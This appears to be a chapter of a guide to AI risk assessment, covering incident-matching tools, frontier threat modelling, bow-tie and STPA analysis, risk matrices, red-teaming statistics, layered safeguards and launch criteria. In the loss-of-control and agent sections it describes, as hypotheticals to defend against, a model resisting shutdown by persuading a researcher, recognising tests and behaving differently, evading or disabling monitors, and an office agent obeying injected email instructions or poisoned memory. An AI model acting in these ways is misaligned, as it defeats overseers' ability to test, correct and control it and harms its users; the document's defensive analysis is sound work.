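Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident fall into the same category on that feature, and 0 otherwise. Each β is the weight of that feature. The similarity of the two written descriptions is *s*, its weight βₜ is 0.503, and *b* is a constant. The function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 without changing the order of the incidents.

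Suppose RiskLens compares the companion with two incidents. In the first, researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, a case that is in the data. In the second, which is invented, an older phone app that ran on fixed rules failed to notice that people seeking emotional support were in crisis. The categories might match like this:

| Feature | Weight | Phishing emails | Support app |
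|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | match | |
| Application domain | 1.058 | | match |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | | |
| Deployment setting | 0.859 | | match |
| Output type | 0.762 | match | |
| Target user group | 0.650 | | match |
| Model class | 0.632 | match | |
| Interaction modality | 0.489 | match | match |
| Total | | 3.061 | 3.056 |

The totals are almost equal, even though the support app failed in the way the team fears most and the phishing case has little in common with the companion except the technology it uses. Text similarity would probably put the support app only slightly ahead. If its description scored 0.3 higher on similarity to the companion's, its total would rise by only 0.15.

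Participants in the user study noticed omissions of this kind, so Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including the type of harm, the way the system failed and the vulnerable groups affected. With these included, technology type fell from first to third in weight. But to match a product with an incident by how the system failed, GPT-4o has to assign a likely failure to a product that may not have failed yet, and that failure is what the matching is meant to find.

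### What an 86 per cent win rate means

Tang and colleagues tested the original version of RiskLens on 50 products, comparing the incidents it recommended with those from a simple search for similar text. They gave GPT-4o unlabelled pairs of incidents, one from each method, and had it choose the more relevant one. It chose the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 pairs, or 86.2 per cent. For a digital wallet, for instance, RiskLens found a case in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations, while the text search returned a dispute over the images used to train Adobe Firefly. On 150 products from a later period, the RiskLens incident was chosen 85.3 per cent of the time.

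The win rate shows that GPT-4o usually rated RiskLens's results above those of a basic text search. But GPT-4o had also assigned the categories and rated the 50,000 pairs of products and incidents from which RiskLens learned its weights. RiskLens had therefore learned to predict the ratings of the same model that later evaluated it. One of the researchers rated 50 of the pairs by the same criteria, with a second checking, and agreed with GPT-4o on 86 per cent of them. This makes it less likely that GPT-4o's judgements differ widely from people's, though a check by people outside the project would be more convincing.

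A win rate is also only a comparison. The better of two incidents may still be useless, and a relevant one may describe a risk that the team has already listed. Nobody counted how many real risks the recommendations added to a team's list. The expanded version won 91.4 per cent of its pairs, up from 86.2 per cent, but the researchers had revised both the features and the judging criteria to reflect concerns from the user study. The rise could come from a better tool, a more favourable test or both.

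The user study had 21 participants, mostly graduate students and researchers who already knew AI. Each drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, and then revised the diagram if their approach had changed. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, from clarity to confidence. The study had no control group, and only the participants rated the plans. People usually think a plan has improved after they spend another hour on it, with or without a tool like RiskLens. One participant said that the incident reports turned a gut feeling into a judgement that felt more defensible. That could reflect better reasoning, or just more examples to support an opinion the participant already held.

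### People first or AI first

The teams in the Govers workshops wanted to develop their own ideas before asking the tool for any. No study here compared the two orders directly, but there are reasons to think the teams were right. Once a group has read ten fluent suggestions, it may spend the session improving those ten. Working separately first also preserves the ideas that the team and the tool would each have found alone. In *Beyond Automation* (2026), an experiment in which people searched software for security flaws, those with access to a language model found 104 distinct problems as a group. Those without one found 62, including 16 that the other group missed, one of them critical. Harms to lonely people differ from software flaws, but a team would still be unwise to assume that people using a model will find everything that people working without one would.

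Consulting several models may add less than consulting several specialists. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers asked models and experts to list the limitations of scientific papers. The models tended to repeat one another, while the experts' lists complemented each other.

The argument for starting with AI is strongest when people do not want to look for risks. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes data scientists who skipped the risk sections of forms or filled them in afterwards to satisfy a client. In the study, 29 practitioners looked for harms in their own projects, first without help and then after reading two AI-written stories. Some read plain stories, while others read surprising and specific ones, such as one in which maintenance software delayed repairs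 to a lift because few people used it, until the lift trapped a disabled employee who depended on it. Readers of the surprising stories spent 16.6 minutes on the task and listed 2.3 harms on average, compared with 8.3 minutes and 1.3 harms for readers of the plain ones. The sample was small, and a striking story can also draw attention to an unlikely harm, but surprising stories still seem a reasonable way to open a session with a reluctant team.

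Hints are more useful early in a session, and full ideas later. For the companion app, a hint might be "bereaved users", and the group would then work out what could go wrong for them. A full idea would be that the app stops answering a widower when his bank card expires. Giving the full idea saves time, but the group learns less and may not look for other ways the app could hurt him. These drawbacks matter less once people have run out of their own ideas.

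The end of the session is the worst time to read the tool's suggestions, though it is when many teams will be most tempted to do so. One participant in the Govers workshops said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". This is only one remark, but it is easy to believe, because a team with five minutes left and an empty column to fill may accept a plausible sentence without checking it.

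The companion team could avoid this by finishing its own list on Tuesday, having someone collect suggestions from a model and an incident search on Wednesday, and meeting again on Thursday to review them. The team should label each suggestion with its source and add it to the list only after someone explains how the harm would happen in this app. If nobody can, the suggestion may be nonsense, or it may concern something nobody in the room understands. A team working on kidney allocation, for example, should ask a transplant nurse before deleting it.

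## Working out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe

There has been no recorded AI catastrophe, so past incidents are little help in working out how one could happen. Developers try to work this out in advance through threat modelling, a method they have adapted from cybersecurity and national security. They produce threat scenarios, which are step-by-step accounts of how an actor, or the model itself, could bring about a severe outcome. Developers should be able to use each scenario to decide which abilities to test for.

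### From an outcome to a test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes how large developers identify ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so this is the companies' own account. Analysts can start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that causes a financial crisis, and ask how a model could help cause it, or start with something the model does well and ask what harm could follow. The Forum recommends combining the two, because analysts who start only from disasters they already fear could overlook a new ability, and those who start only from abilities would collect many scenarios that do little damage.

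For example, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* counts scams that cause significant financial loss on a large scale among its catastrophic outcomes. Suppose a criminal group wins people's trust over weeks of messages and then asks for money. The group has to find people, keep up the conversations and move the money. Suppose that each month it could find 10,000 people, talk to 500 and move money from 2,000 victims. The conversations are the bottleneck, the step that limits the operation. A model that helped only to find people would leave the group with at most 500 victims a month. A model that could hold the conversations would raise the limit to 2,000, and moving the money would become the bottleneck.

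The developer should therefore test long conversations first. Evaluators might have the model exchange messages with volunteers for a month, then compare the volunteers' trust in the model with their trust in a person. They could also run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with a control group that has only existing tools. If the model does well, the developer should test the movement of money next.

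The result depends on what the analysts assume about the group. If it already uses an older model for its conversations, a new one adds less. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) therefore asks companies to record the skills, tools and resources they expect an attacker to have, and to revise these assumptions as attackers change their methods. It also identifies a gap in companies' cyber thresholds, most of which concern help for people with little skill. Few deal with well-resourced experts, who may gain less from a model but could do the most harm.

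### How Meta looks for new scenarios

Version 2 of Meta's framework, dated April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that power. In the first stage, called "anticipate", staff set out each frontier model's expected abilities, planned release, intended uses and required computing power. They then choose a reference class, a set of comparable models from Meta and other developers, and run tests on those models too.

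Staff can compare the new model with the reference class during training. If it writes code much better than any model in the class, they know early that it may need harder cyber tests. But a reference class is least useful for a model that far exceeds all earlier ones, which is also the model most likely to have abilities nobody planned for.

Meta also holds periodic workshops, with outside experts where relevant, to look for new catastrophic outcomes and new routes to known ones. Some of this work needs government officials, who have knowledge that nobody else has. When participants identify a new outcome or scenario, staff design new tests for it.

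An outcome must meet four criteria to enter the framework:

- **Plausible:** the staff can trace a causal path to it and define at least one scenario that they could simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be devastating, on a large scale and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring it about today, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or nobody could feasibly put them right.

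Gradual harms, such as emotional dependence on a companion chatbot, would probably fail the last criterion, and Meta leaves them to its other safety processes. The plausibility criterion keeps the framework practical but excludes any danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate. Meta lists some of these dangers separately for further research, including AI that controls swarms of drones and organisations that become so dependent on AI that their staff can no longer oversee it.

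The tests that follow from a scenario start with easy tasks, which are cheap to run and can rule a danger out. For cyberattacks, the model first tries simple security puzzles. If its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in ten attempts is below 75 per cent in every category, Meta concludes that it does not pose a high risk. This is a sensitive test. A model that succeeds on only 13 per cent of single attempts would reach the mark, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75. Reaching it leads to harder and more realistic tests, and Meta treats the model as high-risk until these are complete. (Senior executives then settle the risk level.)

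For loss of control, Meta asks which safeguards would have to fail first rather than trying to list the harms, many of which it considers impossible to foresee. It concentrates on the ability to evaluate a model before release and to monitor it in use. Evaluation could fail if AI research speeds up so much that new behaviour appears faster than staff can test for it, or if a model recognises a test and behaves differently. Monitoring could fail if a model disables the monitors or learns to evade them. One of Meta's early tests gives a model a main task and a competing side task to see whether it can carry out both at once. A model that can't do this would struggle to pursue a hidden aim while appearing to do its job.

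### Agents that act for a user

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails or making payments, as well as producing text. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026) adapts threat modelling to agents. Teams first identify what they want to protect, such as users' safety, private data and the integrity of the agent's actions, and decide what the agent must never do. They then map how the system really works, including which outside data reaches the model, which tools it can use and where a person must approve an action.

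Outside data matters because a language model receives instructions and information in the same stream of text, so an agent may obey an email that says "send me the accounts", which an ordinary email program would only display. Microsoft therefore treats every point where outside data can influence the agent as high-risk by default, and tries to limit the damage from mistakes instead of assuming it can prevent them all.

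Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) adds four risks that the company's teams look for in agents: misuse of tools, gaining permissions the agent should not have, false information planted in its memory, and interference between agents. These risks arise from what a company connects to a model, so a team that tests the model alone could miss all four. More than 3,000 engineers attended Microsoft's internal workshops on the subject.

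### Techniques from other industries

Aviation, nuclear power and finance have assessed risks for decades. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed more than 100 techniques from these and other fields and proposed ten that AI developers could use for catastrophic risks. They assumed that companies already used some of the ten, but did not measure how many.

A **fishbone diagram** maps the possible causes of one unwanted event. The team writes the event at the head of the fish, draws a bone for each category of cause, such as people, equipment and procedures, and keeps asking how each cause might come about. For a burst aircraft tyre, the team might list mismatched tyres under "equipment", then trace them to a mechanic who replaced one old tyre with a newer version. Koessler and Schuett suggest using the method before testing a model that might resist being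 shut down. Under "people", the team might ask whether the model could persuade a researcher to leave it running, and under "procedures", whether anyone is watching during shift changes. The diagram is quick to draw, but it can't show feedback loops, and if the team leaves out a category, it misses all the causes in that category.

In the **Delphi technique**, a panel of experts estimates the answer to a precise question and gives reasons. Each expert answers alone. The organiser shares the answers and reasons without names, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats, usually for two to four rounds. Suppose eight experts estimate the chance that a model in training will pass a cyber threshold. Seven say 5 per cent, but the eighth says 40 per cent because a new tool has just doubled the scores of a similar model. Averaging their answers would give about 9 per cent and leave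 out the eighth expert's reason. With Delphi, the other seven read about the tool and may change their estimates.

For near-term forecasts and quantities with a known answer, Delphi panels are usually more accurate than averaged individual guesses or ordinary group discussions. There is much less evidence for long-term forecasts, and none of it shows that experts can reliably estimate the probability of an unprecedented event. Outside experts may also need confidential details that a developer will not share.

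**Bow tie analysis** also starts with a single unwanted event, but it maps the safeguards around that event. The team puts causes on the left of the event and consequences on the right. It then writes the controls that should prevent the event between the causes and the event, and the controls that should limit the damage between the event and the consequences. More detailed versions add whatever could make each control fail.

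Suppose an office agent reads a user's email, books her travel and pays invoices with her stored card details. The central event is the agent making a payment she did not want.

| Side | Cause or consequence | Control | What could defeat the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An email contains text telling the agent to pay a stranger | The software marks outside text as untrusted, and the user approves payments to anyone new | The text is convincing enough to fool the model and the user |
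| Cause | The user says "pay the usual supplier" and the agent picks the wrong one | The agent shows her the name and amount first | She approves 40 requests a day and no longer reads them |
| Cause | Someone has planted false bank details in the agent's memory | The user confirms any change to saved details | The request shows only the supplier's name, which is correct |
| Cause | Another agent asks for a payment it has no authority to make | Each agent has its own permissions | An administrator gave both agents the same ones |
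| Consequence | The agent repeats the payment | A daily spending limit | The user raised it for one large purchase and forgot to lower it |
| Consequence | Nobody notices for weeks | An alert after every payment | The alert goes to the inbox that the agent tidies |
| Consequence | Nobody can tell what went wrong | A log links each payment to the text that prompted it | The log leaves out the contents of emails |

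The plan depends heavily on one person's attention, because three of the four preventive rows rely on the user checking a request. Asking her less often, and only about payments that matter, may be safer than asking her every time. The alert should go to her phone.

The diagram does not show how the controls affect one another. Suppose 1,000 emails contain instructions to pay a stranger, and marking outside text stops 950 of them. If the user refuses nine out of ten of the remaining requests, as she normally does with bad requests, about five payments go through. But the 50 emails that got past the first control are probably the most convincing ones. If she refuses only half of those, 25 payments go through.

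**System-theoretic process analysis** (STPA) is a method for finding such interactions. The team first describes the system, the losses it wants to avoid and the dangerous states that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, the team asks whether harm could follow if the action is missing, is taken in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or lasts too long or stops too soon. The team lists the unsafe actions and their causes in a table, which it uses to write new rules for the system.

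Here the user's approval is a control action. It could last too long if the user approves one hotel booking on Monday and the agent treats that approval as permission for another on Friday. It could happen in the wrong circumstances if the agent's summary leaves out the currency and the user agrees to 900 pounds thinking it is 900 yen. No component has broken in either case, so a search for faulty parts would find nothing. Supporters of STPA claim it finds more causes than older techniques, though other specialists think it may only find different ones. Because STPA takes a long time to learn, Koessler and Schuett recommend starting with a bow tie and using STPA for the complicated parts.

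### Where AI companies fall short of older industries

Ziosi and colleagues' 2026 Oxford review found that the use of established risk techniques for frontier AI was still fairly limited. Many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and are less systematic about how people get access to it and what they connect it to. Engineers at a chemical plant might use a hazard and operability study, applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. Someone applying "more" to the office agent would ask what happens if it pays an invoice twice. The method makes people examine the routine parts of a system, which experts at a workshop on catastrophes might never discuss.

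Ziosi and colleagues class this neglect of deployment as a failure to apply what is already known. Microsoft's work on agents and Meta's practice of testing a model with the tools it will have after release partly correct it. Other shortcomings are harder to fix. The older techniques suit systems with clear limits and predictable parts, and work poorly for a general-purpose model whose effects depend on millions of users. Engineers also know from long experience how often a pressure valve fails, but many AI safeguards are too new for comparable figures to exist. A developer could therefore draw a complete bow-tie diagram and still not know how much protection the safeguards in it offer.

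### The objection that no list is complete

Even a developer that used all these techniques well would end up with a list of only the dangers somebody had foreseen. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that such a list cannot show that the total risk is low. They wrote in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, but speak only for themselves. They think superintelligence would most likely end in disaster, but their objection does not depend on that.

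Collman and colleagues compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who must avoid the mines she can detect, get better at detecting them, and allow for those she still can't detect. They examined five frameworks from 2023 to early 2025 and found almost nothing on how to allow for undetected dangers. Anthropic's policy of March 2025, for example, called for a compelling case that no unexamined threat posed a substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a poor understanding of a danger is not evidence that the danger is small.

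They also point out that a model's abilities tend to improve together, so a model that crosses one threshold on the list may have crossed others that nobody thought to include. Safeguards aimed at the listed danger may not protect against the unlisted dangers. They want each developer to publish an estimate of the total risk, including risk from unknown sources, and the amount of risk it is willing to accept.

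Meta has since rewritten its framework. In version 2, the company acknowledges that there may be "unknown unknowns", and its highest risk level includes new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company cannot bound. But someone must notice such a risk before the rule can apply. The framework also sorts models into risk levels without giving a probability for any level. The Frontier Model Forum observes that numerical risk estimates in nuclear engineering often draw on records of component failures, whereas those for frontier AI usually come from expert opinion. A developer that leaves unknown dangers out of its estimates in effect treats their risk as zero. Publishing a number for them, even though it would be a guess, would at least give critics something to dispute.

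A developer can also look for dangers that aren't on its list by running open-ended tests, in which red teamers explore a model without a scenario and report anything that worries them. The workshops can then turn these reports into new scenarios. This is probably the best way to reduce the number of unknown dangers, but it cannot show how many remain. If a team finds nothing in its final week, the model may be safe, or the team may have run out of ideas. A model that recognises a test, as in one of Meta's own scenarios, could also hide the behaviour that the testers are looking for.

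Developers can also respond by leaving a **safety margin**. They can act well before a model reaches a dangerous level, and can test a more powerful version than they plan to release, with the safeguards removed and extra tools and training added. Because abilities are linked, a model far below every known threshold is probably below most unknown ones too. This is less reassuring once the model crosses any known threshold. Meta describes its strengthened tests as finding an upper bound on risk. Collman and colleagues counter that a test can show only the least a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Their logic is right, since even a harder test only raises that lower bound.

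Some margins work whatever causes the failure. A daily limit of £200 on the office agent's card caps the day's losses even if the agent fails in a way nobody imagined. Meta's approach to loss of control has a similar advantage, because one working monitor could interrupt many routes to disaster. But a spending limit does not protect the user's private emails, and no comparable limit exists for dangerous knowledge once a model has given it to someone. Meta's list of safeguards could also be incomplete, just as a list of harms could.

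**Monitoring after release** can reveal failures too rare to appear in testing. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, a test of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of catching it, while a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about ten cases. A developer that first releases a model to a small share of its users can find some of these failures early and correct them. Monitoring works for harms that begin small or are preceded by near misses. However, Meta's framework is meant for harms that are instantaneous or cannot be remedied, and the first case of such a harm may already be the catastrophe. Monitoring is also of little use when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then run a copy that the company can't observe or take back.

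## Ranking risks, testing for them and choosing mitigations

By this stage a team may have listed a hundred possible harms but have time to test for only twenty. It has to decide which twenty, how to test for each, what to change if the results are bad, and what result would be good enough.

### Scoring by likelihood and severity

The usual method is to rate each risk for likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, and place it on a grid called a risk matrix. Risks that are both likely and severe come first. A team can produce a grid in an afternoon that takes an executive only a minute to read.

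Very different risks can share a cell of a risk matrix. Suppose one cell covers likelihoods of 1 to 10 per cent and losses of 1 to 10 million dollars. The expected loss (likelihood multiplied by loss) then ranges from 10,000 dollars to 1 million dollars within that cell. A team that treats every risk in the cell alike could spend as much on the smallest as on one a hundred times larger. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, calls this range compression. He found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

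A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives the example of two machines that leak fuel. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but an ounce counts as negligible and ten pounds as more serious. The weekly spill therefore ranks higher, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week. Similarly, a companion chatbot that flatters its user a little in every reply could be ranked too low.

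Many teams multiply the likelihood and severity ratings to get a score. Krisper objects that the ratings show only an order, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. It can also distort the ranking. Suppose each step on both scales stands for a tenfold increase. A rare catastrophe rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity then has the same expected harm as a moderate risk rated 3 for both, but multiplication gives the catastrophe a score of 5 and the moderate risk a 9. Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent harms are mild and severe ones are rare, which is roughly true of many lists of AI harms.

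Better labels make risk matrices a little easier to understand. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments, with 2,699 people in total, in which a matrix was not always clearer than a paragraph of text. When the underlying scale was uneven, people understood it better with labels that rose in the same way (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than with labels from 1 to 5.

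Krisper would replace matrices with estimated ranges. If between one in 2,000 and one in 200 of the companion's million weekly conversations contain a sign of suicidal thinking, and it misses between 0.5 and 2 per cent of those signs, it would miss between 2.5 and 100 a week. The range is wide but informative. Most of the spread comes from not knowing how many users will be in crisis, so a small first release would narrow it more than another month of laboratory tests.

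Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision, and that some risks, such as loss of control, have no relevant history to estimate from. A reasonable compromise is to use the grid for a first sort, then write a range and the reasons for it beside each of the top twenty or so risks. Irreversible harms should stay near the top whatever their score.

### From a risk to a test

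Each risk near the top of the list needs a test that could show the team it has a problem. The right kind of test depends on the risk:

| Risk | Test | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| The companion misses a hint of suicidal thinking | Clinicians write 1,000 conversations, and testers run them after every change | The reply ignores the hint |
| It helps a user hide an eating disorder | Red teamers, one of whom has treated eating disorders, try for a week | Any advice that would help with concealment |
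| Users come to depend on it | Half of 600 volunteers use it for three months while the rest wait | Users see friends less often than the people waiting do |
| A thief steals the conversation logs | An outside security firm tries to break in | The firm reads a single log |

The 1,000 conversations are a fixed evaluation, which gives a rate the team can compare between versions. Red teaming is better at finding failures that nobody had listed, but two red teams may try such different things that their results aren't comparable.

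Only the trial with volunteers measures what happens to people. A company that skips it will know almost nothing about whether its users are lonelier, however much it knows about what its companion writes. But such trials are slow and expensive, and Ziosi and colleagues report that evaluations with representative numbers of participants are uncommon beyond basic red teaming.

A test can also be too easy. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will later have, and that small changes in wording can alter the results. Test cases may also be tidier than real life. The team developing Copilot Health, Microsoft's health service, worried about users who leave out important details, such as someone who asks about calf pain without mentioning a recent long-haul flight. Together, the two could point to a blood clot. An evaluation that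 used only complete, well-written questions would not reveal this problem.

Outside experts bring knowledge that the developer lacks. Over the past year, Microsoft worked with ten firms with general red-teaming expertise, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Outside experts' assessments are weaker evidence of safety when the developer controls the work. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and in some cases could block publication of bad results.

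### What red-teaming figures can and cannot tell a team

Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, one and a half times as many as the year before. Google's content red team completed at least 350 exercises that year. These counts don't measure how thoroughly each company tested, because an exercise could take an afternoon or a month, and a company may run more of them simply because it has more products.

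The attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a system to misbehave, can easily mislead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, examines a study in which one attack method succeeded 89 per cent of the time and an older one 31 per cent. The newer method had 392 tries at each harmful request and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the older method had only one try. An attack with a 1 per cent chance of working on each try has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392, because 1 − 0.99³⁹² is about 0.98. Much of the newer method's apparent advantage could therefore come from having more tries.

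This matters for products as well as research. Suppose the companion gives a teenager harmful dieting advice 1 per cent of the time she asks. If she asks once a night for 30 days, and the replies are independent, she has about a 26 per cent chance of getting harmful advice at least once. The team should report both the risk per reply and the risk to a user over the month.

A second weakness is that the judge deciding whether an attack worked can make mistakes. Developers often use another language model as the judge, because people cannot read hundreds of thousands of replies. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail in 50 of every 100 attacks. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On the first system it catches 38 of the 50 failures and wrongly flags 8 harmless replies, for a reported failure rate of 46 per cent. On the second it catches 45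 and wrongly flags 15, for a rate of 60 per cent, so a company comparing the two would wrongly think the first was safer.

People also sometimes disagree about the right answer. Two clinicians could reasonably differ over whether gently changing the subject is a good response to a grieving user. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that, for such questions, the usual ways of choosing an AI judge led to one that performed 34 per cent worse than one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

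Red teaming is still useful despite these problems. One transcript in which the companion helps a user hide an eating disorder proves that the problem exists, however many attempts it took, and the team can start fixing it right away. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize comparisons between rates. To compare rates, a team should keep the requests, number of tries and grading rules the same, and have people check the judge's errors separately for each system.

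### Kinds of mitigation

A developer can intervene at many stages, from collecting the training data to monitoring the product after release. If a company removes violent images before training an image model, the model is less likely to learn to draw them realistically. Filtering works less well when the harm comes from ordinary material. For example, a company could not make an AI companion less flattering by deleting every compliment from its training data.

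**Model training** changes how the model responds. People rate its answers or write better ones, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. This could teach the companion to ask a direct question when a user hints at suicide. Developers can also train a model on known attacks, or try to remove one dangerous ability, which is called unlearning. Training makes the old behaviour less likely rather than impossible, so unusual wording may still bring it out.

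**Filters** are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. Engineers can adjust a filter in hours without retraining the model, so this is a common first response to a new problem. Filters also block some harmless requests. If three filters each wrongly block 1 per cent of harmless requests, independently of one another, together they block almost 3 per cent.

**Product design** changes what the system does or can do. Copilot Health asks follow-up questions, with the user's consent, so the user is more likely to mention both the calf pain and the flight. Google's browsing agent may use only data related to its task, and a person must confirm any payment. Some design changes, like the spending limit on the office agent's card, work even if the system fails to recognise danger.

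**Access limits** control who can use a system and for what, through age checks, identity checks or bans on certain uses. They can keep a risky tool away from most people who would misuse it, but some can get around them, such as a 15-year-old who borrows her brother's account. A **staged release** and **monitoring** limit how many people a failure reaches. Microsoft first offered Copilot Health to selected adults in the United States, the group it had studied in its user research.

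There is little evidence on which mitigations work best. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Depending on the risk, 51 to 84 per cent agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would help, and 70 to 86 per cent agreed that assessing risks before release would. These are opinions, and the experts assumed that companies would carry out the measures well under competent regulators. Fewer than 8 per cent of the experts came from industry. Many safeguards are too new to have a track record, so a team has to test its own.

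### A worked case: MAI-Image

Microsoft has published an unusually detailed account of this cycle for its text-to-image models MAI-Image-1 (launched in autumn 2025) and MAI-Image-2 (spring 2026). The developers identified explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks, and began by filtering harmful images out of the training data.

They then tested the first model with no external safeguards. It produced some harmful images, especially in response to prompts written to get round its training. A team needs this test to tell how much its filters reduce harmful output, but the step is easy to skip because no customer would use the model without them.

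Next, the team turned on filters for prompts and finished images and tested again with hostile prompts. A few images still needed a closer look, most of them mild or ambiguous. The team added more detectors and ran a public benchmark, in which the updated safeguards blocked further images.

A final review focused on children and found a risk that a word filter would miss. The model might draw children even when a prompt, such as "people jumping on a trampoline", doesn't mention them. To protect children, the team made the safeguards more sensitive, accepting that they would also block more harmless pictures.

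MAI-Image-2 had the same basic safeguards. Staff reviewed more than 2,000 of its images and found very few that might be harmful, such as one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Microsoft reports that the safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, and the company rated the model's risk as low. It added more filters when it offered the model to other developers, and automated checks on finished images in its own Bing Image Creator.

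The order of work is sound, and the trampoline prompt shows why a team should retest after each fix instead of stopping at the first good result. The evidence for "low" is harder to judge, because Microsoft's account gives no failure rate for any layer and no pass mark set in advance. Even if a review of 2,000 typical images found none of a particular harmful type, that type could still make up about 0.15 per cent of the total, or 1,500 in every million.

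### The arithmetic of layers

Microsoft's approach relies on several imperfect safeguards together catching more than any one would alone. They add less protection if they fail on the same inputs. For example, a convincing email might fool both the office agent's software and its user.

Suppose a model has three safeguards against a certain kind of harmful request. Its training fails to stop 10 per cent of such requests, a filter on prompts misses 20 per cent, and a filter on outputs misses 5 per cent. A request does harm only if it gets past all three. If the failures are independent, the share that gets through is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, which is 1,000 out of a million attempts.

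Now suppose the same requests defeat all three safeguards, so that any request that gets past the output filter also gets past the other two. Then 5 per cent of requests get through, or 50,000 in a million, the same as with the output filter alone. A combined system always blocks at least as many requests as its best layer, but it may not block any more.

Most real systems probably fall somewhere in between, and a small overlap in what the safeguards miss is enough to let many more attempts through. Suppose each safeguard has the same overall miss rate as before, but 1 per cent of the million attempts use a trick that defeats all three, such as a rare language that none of them handles well. Failures on the remaining attempts are independent. About 10,700 attempts now succeed, more than ten times as many as if all failures were independent, and nearly all of them use the trick.

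| How the safeguards fail | Share that gets through | Out of a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Together on 1% of attempts, otherwise independently | about 1.07% | about 10,700 |
| On the same inputs as far as possible | 5% | 50,000 |

A fourth safeguard that misses 10 per cent would cut the independent figure to 100, but it would do almost nothing about the rare language if it shared the others' weakness. The team would gain more from a safeguard that works in another way, such as a limit on how many requests a new account can make. For the same reason, a filter on prompts and a filter on finished pictures are a better pair than two prompt filters trained on the same examples.

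A team can measure how often its safeguards fail on the same requests by sending 10,000 hostile requests through the whole system. If the safeguards are independent, about ten should get through. If 100 do, the team should read them and look for what they have in common. Testing each safeguard separately and multiplying the failure rates would not reveal these shared weaknesses.

Even the full test may underestimate how many attempts get through, because the figures above are for a fixed mix of requests, and a public product's mix will soon change. Once somebody finds the trick, others copy it, and the share of attempts that use it could rise from 1 per cent to 30 per cent within a week. Then 300,000 of the million would get through.

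### Setting the launch criterion first

A launch criterion is a result that a product must reach before release. Ziosi and colleagues put the choice of criteria in the planning stage, before anyone assesses the risks. Older industries have established numerical limits. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For UK nuclear plants, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

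Both industries start from the harm and work back to the machine. Frontier AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which don't state how likely anyone is to be hurt. For a product like the companion, a team can follow the older industries. Suppose the company decides, after talking to clinicians, that it could not defend missing more than ten signs of suicidal thinking a week. It expects 2,000 signs a week, so the limit is 0.5 per cent. The team might then write:

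*Testers will run 1,000 new conversations. The upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate must be below 0.5 per cent. Two clinicians who don't work on the product will grade the replies without knowing which version produced them. If the companion fails, we will not launch until it passes on a fresh set.*

In its earlier retest, the companion missed one of 1,000 conversations. This gave an upper limit of about 0.56 per cent, which narrowly fails this criterion.

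Suppose the team had got the same result without writing down a pass threshold beforehand. One person could point out, correctly, that one miss in 1,000 is an excellent score, and add that 0.56 per cent is close to any threshold the team would have picked. Another could reread the failed conversation and decide that the hint was ambiguous. Removing that miss lowers the upper limit to about 0.37 per cent, so the companion would have passed even the strict version, although nobody had lied and it was no safer than before.

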